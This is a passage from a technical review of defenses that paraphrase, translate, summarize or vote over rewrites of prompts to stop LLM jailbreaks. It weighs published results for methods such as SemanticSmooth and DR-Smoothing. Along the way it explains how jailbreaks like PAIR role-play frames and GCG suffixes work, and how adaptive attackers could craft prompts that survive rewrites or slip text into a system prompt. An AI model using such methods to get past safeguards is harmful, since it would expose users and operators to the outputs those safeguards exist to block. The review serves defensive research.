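Translation may also stop jailbreaks by garbling them. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) describes conversations that try to draw harmful answers from models in languages such as isiXhosa and isiZulu. Replacing machine translation with human translators raised the success rates in those two languages by 28.6% and 30.6%. The study attributes the lower rates under machine translation to poor translation rather than stronger safety training. Google Translate is better in major languages, but errors can build up over three translations in a row.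 On harmless arithmetic problems, the same round trip cut GPT-4's correct answers from 435 to 357 out of 500, so it sometimes destroys information the model needs.

A jailbreak that fails because it was garbled still counts as a success for the defense. But if garbling causes many of the failures, harmless prompts suffer from the same errors, and an attacker can keep trying until a prompt comes through intact. Yung and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by counting how many failed jailbreaks led to a refusal and how many to an irrelevant answer, but they report only the overall success rate.

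### Attackers who expect a rewrite

Jain and colleagues attacked their own paraphrasing defense in two steps. The attacker first finds a string that jailbreaks the target model, then a second string that makes the paraphraser output the first one. With full access to a small open paraphraser, they got it to reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They call the paraphraser Llama 2-7B in one place and Vicuna-7B in another. They report no success rate, so the result shows only that the attack is possible. They point out that the attack would be much harder against a paraphraser whose internals are secret.

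They also argue that a defense can be worth having just because it makes attacks require more computation. Their GCG attack already took 513,000 model evaluations, and defeating a paraphraser as well would add to that. This argument is good for token-level attacks but much weaker for semantic ones, since Wang and colleagues' adaptive PAIR attack needed at most 60 tries per request.

Attackers can prepare for translation too. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) built texts that fooled a sentiment classifier even after a round trip, by translating each candidate during the search and discarding those that stopped working. Varying the languages would make this harder, though texts built to survive two languages survived a third, not used in building them, about 71% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary adversarial texts. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues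 (2025) found that backdoor triggers, which are patterns planted in training data to set off harmful behavior later, survived round trips through three languages.

An attacker who can't predict the rewrite can optimize against a sample of possible rewrites. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) applies this method to documents with hidden instructions, which a system retrieves when they match a user's query. Paraphrasing the query typically weakened the attack by less than 10%, and optimizing the document against several paraphrases restored its full effect. Unlike a jailbreak defense, this defense rewrites the user's query and leaves the attacker's text unchanged. But the method should also work for jailbreaks, since the attacker only needs a paraphraser that behaves roughly like the defender's.

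### Results on newer models

Most of the results above come from Vicuna and other 2023 models. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest later test of paraphrasing in *PandaGuard*, using 19 attacks on 49 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They used Llama-3.1-8B to paraphrase the prompts. They rank paraphrasing among the strongest defenses and call it "a practical middle ground" between safety, cost and the quality of answers.

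Many of the attacks were semantic, so this result is more favorable than one would expect from the arguments about meaning. There is still reason for caution. None of the attacks took the defense into account, so they again show how well transferred prompts survive rewording. Shen and colleagues also counted only a score of 10 out of 10 as a jailbreak, which favors the defense.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B and found that paraphrasing had limited effect and success rates stayed high. The two results may be compatible, since this study tested a single weak model while the other covered many, and the attacks and judges also differed. The 5% that Jain and colleagues reported on the same small model was for GCG alone. Both Vicuna findings would make sense if paraphrasing removes nonsense suffixes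 but leaves most readable jailbreaks working.

No published study seems to have retested round-trip translation against jailbreaks on models from 2025 or 2026. PandaGuard includes a defense called BackTranslation and describes it as translation across languages, but the method it cites, from Wang and colleagues, uses no second language. The nearest recent experiment is in *Obscure but Effective* (2026), which studies jailbreaks in classical Chinese. Translating the text before a filter checked the output lowered the success rate on DeepSeek-Reasoner from 36% to 26%. Because the text was translated only one way, to help the filter, the result is weak evidence about round-trip translation.

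Newer models also tend to accept fewer jailbreak prompts, so a rewrite has fewer to stop. Without any added defense, PAIR succeeded on 74% of requests to Vicuna-7B in Chen and colleagues' tests, but on only 14% to GPT-5 and 1% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it still succeeded on 61% to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates below 9% for every type of attack on three more recent models. Those are rates per attempt, so an attacker with many attempts would do better, but they are far below the 98% that PAIR achieved on Vicuna. On a model that already refuses more than nine attempts in ten, a rise in accepted requests much smaller than the one on Llama-3.1-8B could cancel whatever protection the rewrite adds.

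## Summarizing or compressing the prompt to expose the request

A summary can drop a fictional frame that a faithful paraphrase would keep. The earlier prompt, in which an old baker in a stage play teaches an apprentice to make a lemon cake, could reasonably be summarized as "Write a baker's speech about making lemon cake" or, more drastically, as "Explain how to make a lemon cake". If the request were harmful, the second summary would expose it, and a well-trained model would probably refuse.

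The details a summary can safely leave out depend on what the user wants. A prompt asking for a play that contains a dangerous recipe might come from a playwright who wants the play or an attacker who wants only the recipe. There is therefore good reason for a general-purpose summarizer to keep the fictional framing.

### A summary that kept most of the frame

Ji and colleagues illustrate summarizing with a PAIR prompt about mail fraud. The prompt casts the model as a character in a story, sets the story in a world where crime is legal, makes the fraud necessary to the plot and asks for the steps. It also tells the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. Vicuna-13B summarized the prompt, cutting it from about 80 words to 36. The summary dropped the claim that crime is legal but kept the character, the plot and the required opening, to which it added the name of the crime.

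Ji and colleagues write only that summarizing "can potentially remove the fictional context", and here it removed a small part. The shorter prompt may still be easier to refuse, because the crime takes up more of it and one excuse is gone. Summarizing defended against PAIR better than any of their other six rewrites, so even partial removal seems to help.

Vicuna also failed to pick out what mattered in other prompts. When it summarized a GCG prompt, it included much of the nonsense suffix in the request, which then also asked for humor and dice. When it summarized a harmless request for a film review, it left out the instruction to write in English. This omission wouldn't affect an English-speaking user, but losing a different instruction might.

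### Summarizing around harmful keywords

Rahman and Harris (2025), in *Summary the Savior*, steer the summary toward anything in the prompt that might be harmful. Their defense takes three steps before the target model sees anything:

1. A fine-tuned Llama 2-7B lists the harmful keywords in the prompt.
2. A second fine-tuned Llama 2-7B writes the summary. Its input is the prompt, those keywords, some fixed ones such as "illegal" and "adult", and an instruction to say, with reasons, whether the prompt is harmful, harmless or ambiguous.
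3. A simple classifier looks at which words the summary contains and assigns the prompt to one of the three classes.

The target model never receives the summary. It gets the original prompt if the class is "harmless", the original prompt with a warning to be careful if the class is "ambiguous", and nothing if the class is "harmful".

Because the summary only determines whether the original prompt reaches the model, a summary that omits the harmful request lets the jailbreak through. If the summary replaced the prompt, the model would never read the omitted request. Rahman and Harris give an example in which a request for adult content is disguised as a programming task. An ordinary summary obscured the important details, while their guided summary identified the prompt as harmful.

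Eleven kinds of classifier were right 66–81% of the time when given the prompts themselves and 94–95% when given the summaries. The classifier probably contributes little to the higher accuracy, because the summarizer is instructed to write a verdict and the classifier mostly has to find it. That would explain why simple and complex classifiers scored almost the same on the summaries. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied both the labels and the example summaries for training, so the 95% partly measures how well a small model imitates a larger one, not how often people would agree with the verdict.

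For the main test, Rahman and Harris ran the ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench (PAIR, GCG, PromptRS and a popular handwritten template) on Vicuna-13B, Llama 2-7B and GPT-4. With the defense, the success rate was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of attack and model. The exception was PAIR on Vicuna, where it fell from 69% to 22%.

These are excellent results, but the test was probably too easy. All the jailbreaks were transfer attacks. The training data also draws on JailbreakBench, so the keyword extractor may have been trained on the harmful requests in the test prompts, even if not on the jailbreaks built around them. The undefended and defended rates come from different judges, which could matter for PAIR but not for PromptRS or the handwritten template, where the defense blocked every prompt.

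Rahman and Harris attribute the 22% PAIR result on Vicuna to prompts that their classifier called ambiguous and that Vicuna answered despite the warning. They also report that only 29% of the ambiguous PAIR prompts worked on Vicuna. Both figures can be right only if the classifier called about three-quarters of the PAIR prompts ambiguous (0.22 / 0.29 ≈ 0.76). In that case, the summary usually did not establish whether a PAIR prompt was harmful, and most of the protection came from the warning and the target model's own safety training. GPT-4 followed the warning every time, but 76% of the ambiguous prompts would have worked on that model without the warning.

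Blocking every ambiguous prompt would have stopped the remaining attacks on Vicuna too, but it would also block prompts from novelists. When Rahman and Harris tested 200 mostly harmless prompts, blocking raised the refusal rate from 3% to 9% on Vicuna and from 7% to 12% on Llama 2, while the warning left both rates unchanged.

### Extracting the intent and adding it as a hint

In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) also try to find the request inside the prompt, but by deleting words rather than writing a summary. They train a small model to estimate the probability that each word is worth keeping, and delete every word that scores below one half. From the baker prompt, the model might keep only "make a lemon cake". This method is fast, and it can't add words the user didn't write.

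To train it, Li and colleagues built 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, a little over half of them harmless. They had language models either shorten a long prompt to its intent or pad a short request with extra context. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so the researchers sent these to less restricted models. An algorithm then matched the words in each short version to those in the long one to label which words to keep.

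The target model receives the user's prompt unchanged. The extracted words go into the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message, in the form "The user wants you to…". The rewrite serves as a hint. It doesn't replace the prompt or control whether an answer is released, so the outcome still depends on how the target model responds to the hint.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, had proposed a simpler version without a compressor. The target model first states the essential intention behind the prompt and then answers in the same conversation. Li and colleagues compared the two on JailbreakBench's ready-made attacks against Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Averaged over four attacks and three models, the success rate was 35% without a defense, 10% with Intention Analysis and 1% with SecurityLingua. In half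 of the twelve combinations the attack hardly ever worked on the undefended model, so the averages depend on the other six:

| Attack and model | No defense | Intention Analysis | SecurityLingua |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 71% | 11% | 0% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptRS, Llama 2-7B | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| PromptRS, GPT-3.5 | 93% | 23% | 5% |
| PromptRS, GPT-4 | 78% | 33% | 3% |

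A trained extractor apparently finds the request more reliably than the target model does when prompted to find it. Intention Analysis relies on the target model to identify the request, even though the jailbreak is designed to mislead that model. *Mitigating Jailbreaks* (2025), which fine-tunes models to infer intent, likewise describes Intention Analysis as not robust enough against attackers with a large budget.

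The comparison leaves out Vicuna, the only JailbreakBench model on which the handwritten template works. A hint can help only if the model refuses the request once it recognizes it. Vicuna responded poorly to Rahman and Harris's warning, which suggests that SecurityLingua would do worse on Vicuna.

Li and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, and an attacker could try to exploit several weaknesses in the design. Because the compressor only deletes words, it can't turn a roundabout phrase into a plain one. In their printed example, a role-play about a crime novel asks for a plan to sell illegal goods, and the compressor extracts that request almost perfectly. But the prompt contains the word "illegal", which a more careful attacker would avoid. The compressor also kept the word "theoretical", which was part of the role-play framing. Deletion can also reverse a meaning, as when "Don't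 tell my guests how to make the cake" becomes "tell my guests how to make the cake". Finally, the compressor's output goes from the user's message into the system prompt, which models tend to give more weight to. An attacker who learns which words the compressor keeps could use it to insert text there.

The hint adds only 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds on average, whereas SmoothLLM added 4,260 tokens in the same test. With the hint, GPT-4 refused none of the harmless benchmark questions, and its average score rose from 69.7 to 72.0. However, those questions covered only science, general knowledge and math. A novelist's request would be a harder test, since the hint might be "The user wants you to plan a robbery".

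*SAID* (2025) describes a similar but stricter design. The model extracts the user's intents, checks each one separately and refuses the whole prompt if any looks unsafe. This helps when an attacker hides one harmful request among harmless ones, but each additional intent raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags a harmless intent 2% of the time, independently of the others, a prompt with five harmless intents has about a 10% chance of being refused.

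### Treating lost content as a warning sign

All of these defenses need the summary or extraction to contain the harmful request. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to use the cases where it doesn't. A language model first turns the prompt into a structured outline. A second call reconstructs the prompt from the outline alone, and a third compares the reconstruction with the original. If important content is missing, the system blocks the prompt. The reasoning is that a jailbreak often scatters or disguises its request, so an outline is likely to miss part of it, but should preserve an honest request.

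In a separate check, a model directly judges whether the original prompt is harmful. The system blocks the prompt if it fails either check. Otherwise, the user gets the target model's answer to the original prompt.

Yin and colleagues prove that if two prompts produce the same outline but differ in some detail, no reconstruction from the outline is guaranteed to get that detail right for both. This is true of any summary, and it doesn't show that jailbreaks lose more detail than harmless prompts do. There is reason to expect semantic jailbreaks to lose less. For example, "A character in a story explains a crime" is easy to outline and reconstruct with both the fictional frame and the request intact.

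Their own results bear this out. They ran each half of the defense separately on Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model. PAIR supplied one set of jailbreaks. The second set, DAN, consists of handwritten prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. The third, CodeAttack, mostly hides the request in pieces of computer code that the model has to put together. These are the attack success rates:

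| Defense | PAIR | DAN | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 43% | 15% |
| Reconstruction only | 34% | 42% | 0.4% |
| Direct check only | 5% | 33% | 9% |
| Both | 5% | 25% | 0.1% |

Reconstruction nearly eliminates CodeAttack but does almost nothing against DAN and little against PAIR. Adding it to the direct check doesn't improve the PAIR result. DAN's success rate does fall, to 25%, but reconstruction alone stopped only about two of the 167 DAN prompts that otherwise worked, so adding it to the direct check should have left the rate at about 32%. The rest of the drop presumably comes from variation between runs.

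Unlike the other two groups, Yin and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the full defense. PAIR succeeded on 10% of 100 requests and AutoDAN on 22%. These rates are low compared with the 44% that adaptive PAIR reached against back-translation on Vicuna, but Qwen is a much stronger model than Vicuna. Given the results above, the direct check probably accounts for most of the protection against PAIR.

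### Answering without seeing the question

A more drastic option is to keep the user's words away from the model that writes the answer. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) does this for chatbots that answer questions from a collection of documents, such as a company's help pages. Normally, such a system finds the relevant documents and gives them to a language model together with the question. In *Highlight & Summarize*, a "highlighter" instead reads the question and selects passages from the documents. A "summarizer" then reads only those passages, infers a likely question, and writes the answer.

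This defense summarizes the documents, not the prompt, despite its name. An ordinary program checks that every passage the highlighter selects is an exact, unbroken quotation that meets a minimum word count. Even if a jailbreak works on the highlighter, the highlighter can't pass it on.

The test used 1,028 prompts from a public hacking challenge, all designed to make a model send an email without permission. The prompts succeeded 81% of the time against an ordinary document chatbot and 93% of the time against the highlighter alone, but never against the complete system. The highlighter was no more resistant than the chatbot, so the protection came entirely from the restriction on what it could pass on.

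Cherubin and Paverd also bound the number of outputs that an attacker can reliably make the system write. For any one input, at most 1/β different outputs can each have a probability of β or more. A model that can receive |P| different inputs therefore has at most |P|/β outputs that an attacker can produce with probability β or more. In an ordinary chatbot, |P| grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. In their system, a document of N tokens contains at most K · N passages of up to K tokens, so a 1,000-token document contains at most 100,000 passages of up to 100 tokens. Allowing several passages at once multiplies the number of possible inputs, but there are still far fewer of them than possible prompts.

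The bound limits the number of possible outputs but not the harm they do, and the attacker can still influence which passages the highlighter selects. Cherubin and Paverd describe an attacker who picks single words out of a reimbursement policy until they spell out that the user has won a voucher. Requiring at least five consecutive words rules out that example, but it wouldn't rule out quoting half a sentence. From "Refunds are available within 30 days unless the item was on sale", an attacker might get the highlighter to select only the first six words, and the chatbot's reply would then wrongly imply that sale items can be refunded. Cherubin and Paverd argue that a minimum length makes such attacks very hard, but they don't report a success rate for them.

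The design suits customer support and questions about policies or manuals, if the operator trusts the documents. It can't write a poem, revise a user's letter or hold an open-ended conversation, because the answering model isn't told what the user wants. It also can't answer some questions about the documents. If someone asks for the total of their annual leave and public holidays, the summarizer receives both numbers but no instruction to add them.

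Within those limits, the most accurate version correctly answered 95% of answerable questions on one set of documents and 89% on another, compared with 94% and 86% for the ordinary system. It took about 8.7 seconds per question instead of 0.8. When the documents didn't contain the answer, it declined to answer only about 1% of the time, compared with 24% for the ordinary system.

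## Voting over several rewrites

A jailbreak can survive one kind of rewrite but not another, and a defender usually can't tell in advance which kind will stop it. SemanticSmooth therefore rewrites the prompt in several ways and takes a vote. It follows the same steps as SmoothLLM, but uses a language model to reword each copy of the prompt instead of scrambling characters. Ji and colleagues released it as a preprint in February 2024 and published a revised paper in December 2025.

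### Seven rewrites and a vote

There are seven kinds of rewrite. Here is what each might do to the misspelled prompt "Explian how the baker makes a lemon cake":

| Rewrite | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Corrects typos and grammar | "Explain how the baker makes a lemon cake" |
| Tense | Puts all verbs in the past tense | "Explained how the baker made a lemon cake" |
| Synonyms | Replaces nouns and verbs | "Describe how the pastry cook prepares a citrus gateau" |
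| Translation | Translates into French and asks for a reply in English | "Expliquez comment le boulanger fait un gâteau au citron" |
| Summary | Shortens the prompt | "Explain making lemon cake" |
| Paraphrase | Rewords every sentence | "Set out the baker's way of producing a cake flavored with lemon" |
| Layout | Sorts the prompt under headings | "Task: explain how to make a lemon cake. Requirement: describe the baker's method" |

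The target model writes the rewrites itself, following a separate instruction for each kind. For summaries, it is told to make the text as short as possible without leaving out any "critical elements", which may be why the summary of the mail-fraud prompt kept so much of its story.

For each prompt, the system generates ten rewrites, often several of the same kind. Rewrites of the same kind can differ in wording because the model samples its output at random. GPT-3.5-turbo classifies the answer to each rewrite as complying or refusing, and the user gets a random answer from whichever group is larger.

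Voting over ten rewrites takes about 30 model calls per prompt, ten each for rewriting, answering and judging. Ji and colleagues don't specify what happens when five answers comply and five refuse.

The defense uses GPT-3.5-turbo to check answers, and the main experiments also used it to score the attacks. If it misclassifies a harmful answer as a refusal, the defense may return that answer, and the scoring may then count it as safe. Scores from a GPT-4 judge rank the defenses in much the same order, so the overlap probably didn't distort the comparison much.

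### One jailbreak after each rewrite

Ji and colleagues print what happened to one PAIR prompt on Vicuna-13B. The prompt casts the model as a detective who suspects that an apparently natural death was a poisoning, and it asks how the killer could have done it. Without a defense, Vicuna answered. They then tried each kind of rewrite once:

- The spelling correction returned the prompt unchanged, because it contained no errors. Vicuna answered.
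- The tense change moved the scene into the past, and Vicuna answered.
- The synonyms turned the wealthy businessman into a "prosperous entrepreneur" who had "expired". Vicuna answered.
- The French translation lost the word "natural" both times it occurred, which garbled part of the question. Vicuna answered anyway.
- The paraphrase reworded every sentence but kept the detective. Vicuna answered.
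- The summary dropped the detective and left a mystery to solve, followed by the request. Vicuna refused.
- The layout change also dropped the detective. It put the mystery under "Task" and the request under "Requirement", and Vicuna refused.

The two versions that Vicuna refused were the only two that no longer gave it a role to play. This suggests that the jailbreak depended largely on the role, as one would expect of a semantic jailbreak. But in the same example, Vicuna also refused a paraphrase by GPT-3.5 that kept the detective and differed little from Vicuna's own, so the wording or chance evidently mattered too.

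The preprint has a similar example for AutoDAN, and both versions have one for GCG. The results for the three prompts were:

| Rewrite | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | refused | answered | answered |
| Tense | refused | answered | answered |
| Synonyms | answered | answered | answered |
| Translation | refused | answered | answered |
| Paraphrase | refused | refused | answered |
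| Summary | refused | refused | refused |
| Layout | refused | refused | refused |

Almost any change stopped the GCG prompt, while the two readable jailbreaks still worked after most of the changes. Each result is a single draw, and the researchers chose the prompts as illustrations. The refusals printed for AutoDAN and PAIR after the layout change are identical, down to a misspelled word, so one may be a copying error. Still, the pattern fits the idea that semantic jailbreaks fail mainly when a rewrite breaks up the prompt.

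### A network that chooses the rewrites

SemanticSmooth has three variants. The first uses the same kind of rewrite for all ten copies, for instance ten summaries. The second picks a kind at random for each copy, with all seven equally likely. The third uses a small network to set the probability of each kind based on the prompt.

The choice of rewrites matters for the detective prompt. Suppose each kind of rewrite always gives the result above, and a tie counts as compliance, so a vote over ten copies needs at least six refusals to block the prompt. If all seven kinds are equally likely, the model refuses any one copy with probability 2/7, and the chance of six or more refusals is about 4%. If the network gives the summary and the layout change a combined probability of 80%, that chance rises to about 97%. In the experiments on Vicuna, random choice did worse against every attack than always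 summarizing, and the learned choice did better than both.

The network consists of an existing sentence encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and one trainable layer on top. Training maximizes this reward:

E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))]

Here x′ is a jailbreak, x is a harmless prompt, T is a rewrite that the network samples, F is the target model, and E is the average. JUDGE is +1 for compliance and −1 for refusal, so the first term is +1 when the model refuses a jailbreak and −1 when it complies. CORRECT is +1 for a correct answer to a harmless prompt and −1 for anything else, including a refusal, so the second term lowers the reward for rewrites that damage harmless prompts. If r is the share of jailbreaks that the model refuses and c is the share of harmless prompts that it answers correctly, the total reward is 2(r + c) − 2, so one more percentage point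 of refused jailbreaks raises the reward as much as one more point of correct answers.

The reward scores each rewrite separately and doesn't include the vote, so training takes less compute. But equal increases in reward can have very different effects on the vote. Raising the refusal rate on a jailbreak from 10% to 30% increases the reward as much as raising it from 40% to 60%. With ten copies, the first improvement raises the chance of a majority refusal from almost zero to 5%, and the second raises it from 17% to 63%.

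The reward also doesn't encourage variety, since for any given prompt it is highest when the network puts all its probability on the kind of rewrite that works best. So as the network gets better at choosing, SemanticSmooth becomes more like a vote over ten rewrites of the same kind. Mixing different kinds is useful mainly when the network is unsure which will work best.

### What the network learned to recognize

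In the preprint, Ji and colleagues plotted the network's average choices for Vicuna. The network favored summaries and layout changes for jailbreaks, but spelling correction and tense changes, which leave most of the text unchanged, for harmless prompts. They explain that large changes disrupt attacks, while small ones preserve the answers to harmless prompts.

To choose this way, the network has to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts before the target model answers. It is in effect a jailbreak detector, and part of SemanticSmooth's success may come from detection. The network was trained on only 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless ones. These were all different from the test prompts, but GCG and PAIR were also two of the main attacks in the test. The PAIR prompts may be especially easy to recognize, because Vicuna-13B wrote them all and they probably share a style.

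Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other prompts. The network also chose strong rewrites for AutoDAN prompts, and the learned variant did well against PromptRS and two sets of handwritten jailbreaks, none of which were in its training data. It also treated a second set of harmless prompts correctly. But many handwritten jailbreaks are easy to recognize because they tell the model to ignore its rules. A short fictional request without such an instruction would be a harder test. The 50 harmless training prompts came from a benchmark of formatting instructions, such as writing without capital letters, so a novelist's harmless request for a crime scene would also be a harder test.

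One clear advantage of using the detector to pick a rewrite, rather than to block prompts, is that a harmless prompt that looks suspicious gets summarized and still receives an answer. Mistaking a jailbreak for a harmless prompt is worse, because the jailbreak then gets only a spelling check, which had no effect on the detective prompt. An adaptive attacker's search would tend to find jailbreaks like this.

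The ten votes also add less protection than ten independent votes would, because the rewrites are often similar. Ten spelling corrections of a correctly spelled prompt may all be identical, and ten summaries by the same model will usually resemble one another. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested the summary-only variant against jailbreaks that hide the request in an encoded form and target models that read both images and text. The combined attacks succeeded 81% of the time with five summaries and 83% with ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). If a summary fails to expose the request, more summaries will probably fail too.

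### Reading GCG suffixes through their rewrites

Vicuna's paraphrases of GCG prompts often contain a readable instruction in place of the nonsense suffix. Ji and colleagues noticed that Vicuna's answers to the original prompts sometimes followed the same instruction, for example by being humorous. They suspected that the paraphrase had recovered what the suffix meant to the model.

To test this, they collected several suffixes that each jailbroke Vicuna on the same harmful request. Vicuna then rewrote every combination of request and suffix. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a response to one of the original GCG prompts and were asked to pick the rewrite that matched it. All the options contained the same harmful request, so workers could identify the match only from traces of the suffix.

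| Kind of rewrite | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Spelling | 62% |
| Summary | 68% |
| Paraphrase | 74% |

According to the main text, workers chose between two rewrites, so guessing would give 50%. But the examples in the workers' instructions have three and four options, so guessing would give 33% or 25%. The paper doesn't give the number of judgments. If there were 100 for each kind of rewrite, with two options each, 62% would be about 2.4 standard errors above chance, and the other two results would be clearer.

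The workers evidently found a real connection between the rewrites and the answers, but it may be a simple one. In all three examples shown in the preprint, the suffix contains ordinary words among the nonsense, such as "mathematics", "poem" and "OpenGL", a graphics library. Vicuna could easily draw on these words both when it answers the prompt and when it rewrites it. The workers would then match the rewrite to the answer even if the rest of the suffix had no meaning.

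Ji and colleagues also sort the 83 paraphrases with recognizable instructions into familiar jailbreak strategies. They count 25 with instructions for an odd output format, 23 for code, 17 for a change of tone, 10 for role play and 8 for another language or style of language. They conclude that GCG uses strategies similar to those of readable jailbreaks. But these strategies don't seem to be the main reason GCG works, because Vicuna refuses most GCG prompts after paraphrasing. It refuses the printed example even though its paraphrase spells out instructions for a strange format and a humorous tone. The readable words seem to influence how the model answers, while whether it answers at all seems to depend mostly on the exact string.

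They also measured how natural the rewritten prompts looked. On their perplexity scale, GCG prompts scored 8.29, plain requests 2.95 and paraphrased GCG prompts 3.42. These scores are probably logarithms of perplexity, since GCG text usually has a perplexity in the thousands. They say that every type of rewrite lowered the score by at least 41%, but their figures show that replacing words with synonyms lowered it by only 37%.

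### Adding noise before the rewrite

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, or DR-Smoothing, combines SmoothLLM with SemanticSmooth. Lin and colleagues adapted the idea from an image-recognition defense that adds random noise to a picture, cleans it up with a second program and then classifies it. DR-Smoothing first damages each copy of the prompt by inserting, replacing or deleting random characters or words. One of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites then turns the copy back into normal text. The target model answers every repaired copy, and a majority vote decides the outcome.

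If more than half the answers comply, the system returns the model's answer to the original question. The rewrites serve only as a check and don't produce this answer, so any damage they do to a prompt should not affect harmless users. Lin and colleagues write the returned answer as LLM(G), where G is the harmful request without the jailbreak around it. A real system receives only the complete prompt, so they presumably mean the answer to that. If so, a jailbreak that passes the vote reaches the model intact.

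Repairing the noised prompt could also restore the jailbreak. Lin and colleagues argue that the final text still differs from the original, because the noise changes a few words while the rewrite changes the whole prompt. This argument is convincing for GCG, since no rewriter can restore an exact nonsense string, but less so for a semantic jailbreak. In their printed PAIR example, the repaired prompt has new wording but still casts the model as a security expert with the same assignment.

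They compared the two defenses on four models, with a learned choice of rewrite in both. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. These are the success rates for transfer attacks on three of the models:

| Attack and model | No defense | SemanticSmooth | DR-Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 98% | 22% | 20% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 14% | 10% |
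| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 24% | 12% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna-7B | 80% | 44% | 38% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 46% | 38% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 38% | 31% |

DR-Smoothing is essentially SemanticSmooth with a noise step added first, so the last two columns show the effect of the noise. The gain is small but appears in every row. The PAIR rates are all even percentages, which suggests that the test used 50 requests. If so, the gap on Vicuna would be a single prompt. With adaptive PAIR, the rates for SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing were 28% and 22% on Vicuna, and 22% and 16% on GPT-3.5.

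The type of noise made a larger difference. In a separate test with ten copies and 10% noise, swapping characters cut GCG's success rate from 95% to 3% but PAIR's only from 98% to 72%. Substituting words cut GCG's rate to 17% and PAIR's to 50%. Replacing words damages a prompt's meaning more than misspelling them does, so these results would make sense if PAIR depends more on meaning than GCG does. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's main comparison reports a 52% success rate for PAIR against SmoothLLM, which also swaps characters.

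Lin and colleagues also found that two copies protected a model against GCG almost as well as ten, with attack success rates of at most 1% in both cases. They present two copies as a setting that uses less computation, but it is also stricter, because a majority for compliance requires both copies to comply. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of the copies of a harmless prompt, a two-copy vote will refuse that prompt about 10% of the time, while a ten-copy vote will almost never refuse it.

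Their results for harmless instructions are hard to reconcile with the design. On Vicuna, the share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 38.1% to 30.5% with a random choice of rewrite, and to 36.7% with the learned choice. If the system returned the original answer whenever the vote allowed it, false refusals would have to explain nearly all of the drop. With random choice, the system would have to refuse about one harmless instruction in five, which seems far too many for tasks like writing a letter. Perhaps they scored answers to the repaired prompts instead, as they do in one printed example.

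### Searching for a fixed rule

A defender can also search for the changes that work best. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best way to insert punctuation before, after or around words at certain relative positions in the prompt. The defense then applies the same rule to every prompt, without a vote or rewriting by a language model, so it adds no model calls.

A genetic algorithm found the rule. It started with 50 random rules and ran for 105 generations. In each generation, it tested every rule on 230 jailbreak prompts, but no harmless ones, then combined and mutated the best rules. This took about 1.2 million model answers. A judge model rated from 0 to 10 how fully each answer met the harmful request, and the algorithm favored rules that led to low ratings and made short insertions.

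Reš and colleagues then tried the rule on 33 open models with 22 attacks. The average rating fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers rated 8 or higher fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Answers to short harmless questions were only slightly worse, averaging 8.35 out of 10 compared with 8.62 before. The researchers describe the rule as one of several layers of protection, which seems right because more than a quarter of the answers to attacks are still seriously harmful.

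The rule also lowered the ratings for many of the semantic attacks. For one attack that wraps the request in a misleading context, the median fell from 9 to 3. But a low rating doesn't always mean a refusal, because the judge also gives low ratings to irrelevant answers.

It is also unclear whether the search was worthwhile, because Reš and colleagues didn't compare their rule with the same amount of random punctuation. They call this the most important missing experiment. They didn't test adaptive attacks either. A fixed rule is probably an easier target than random noise, since an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past it once can reuse that prompt on the same model.

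### Why guarantees for noise don't extend to rewrites

Lin and colleagues call DR-Smoothing a guaranteed defense. The guarantee rests on their bound for α, the probability that the model refuses a single copy. To turn the bound into a rule about noise, they assume that α grows with the fraction q of the prompt that the noise changes:

α(q) ≥ α(0) + L · q

With α(0) = 0, the defense then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

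q ≥ (1 / 2L) · (1 + √((2/N) · ln(1/ε))).

For ten copies and a 95% target, this means L · q must be at least 0.89. If each 1% of noise adds ten percentage points to the refusal rate, changing 9% of the prompt is enough. If it adds only two points, the noise has to change 44% of the prompt.

The paper calls L a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, but the formula needs a minimum rate at which refusals increase. No theorem provides that minimum for a semantic jailbreak, and the paper doesn't measure it. The guarantee is therefore only that the defense works if noise makes the model refuse often enough.

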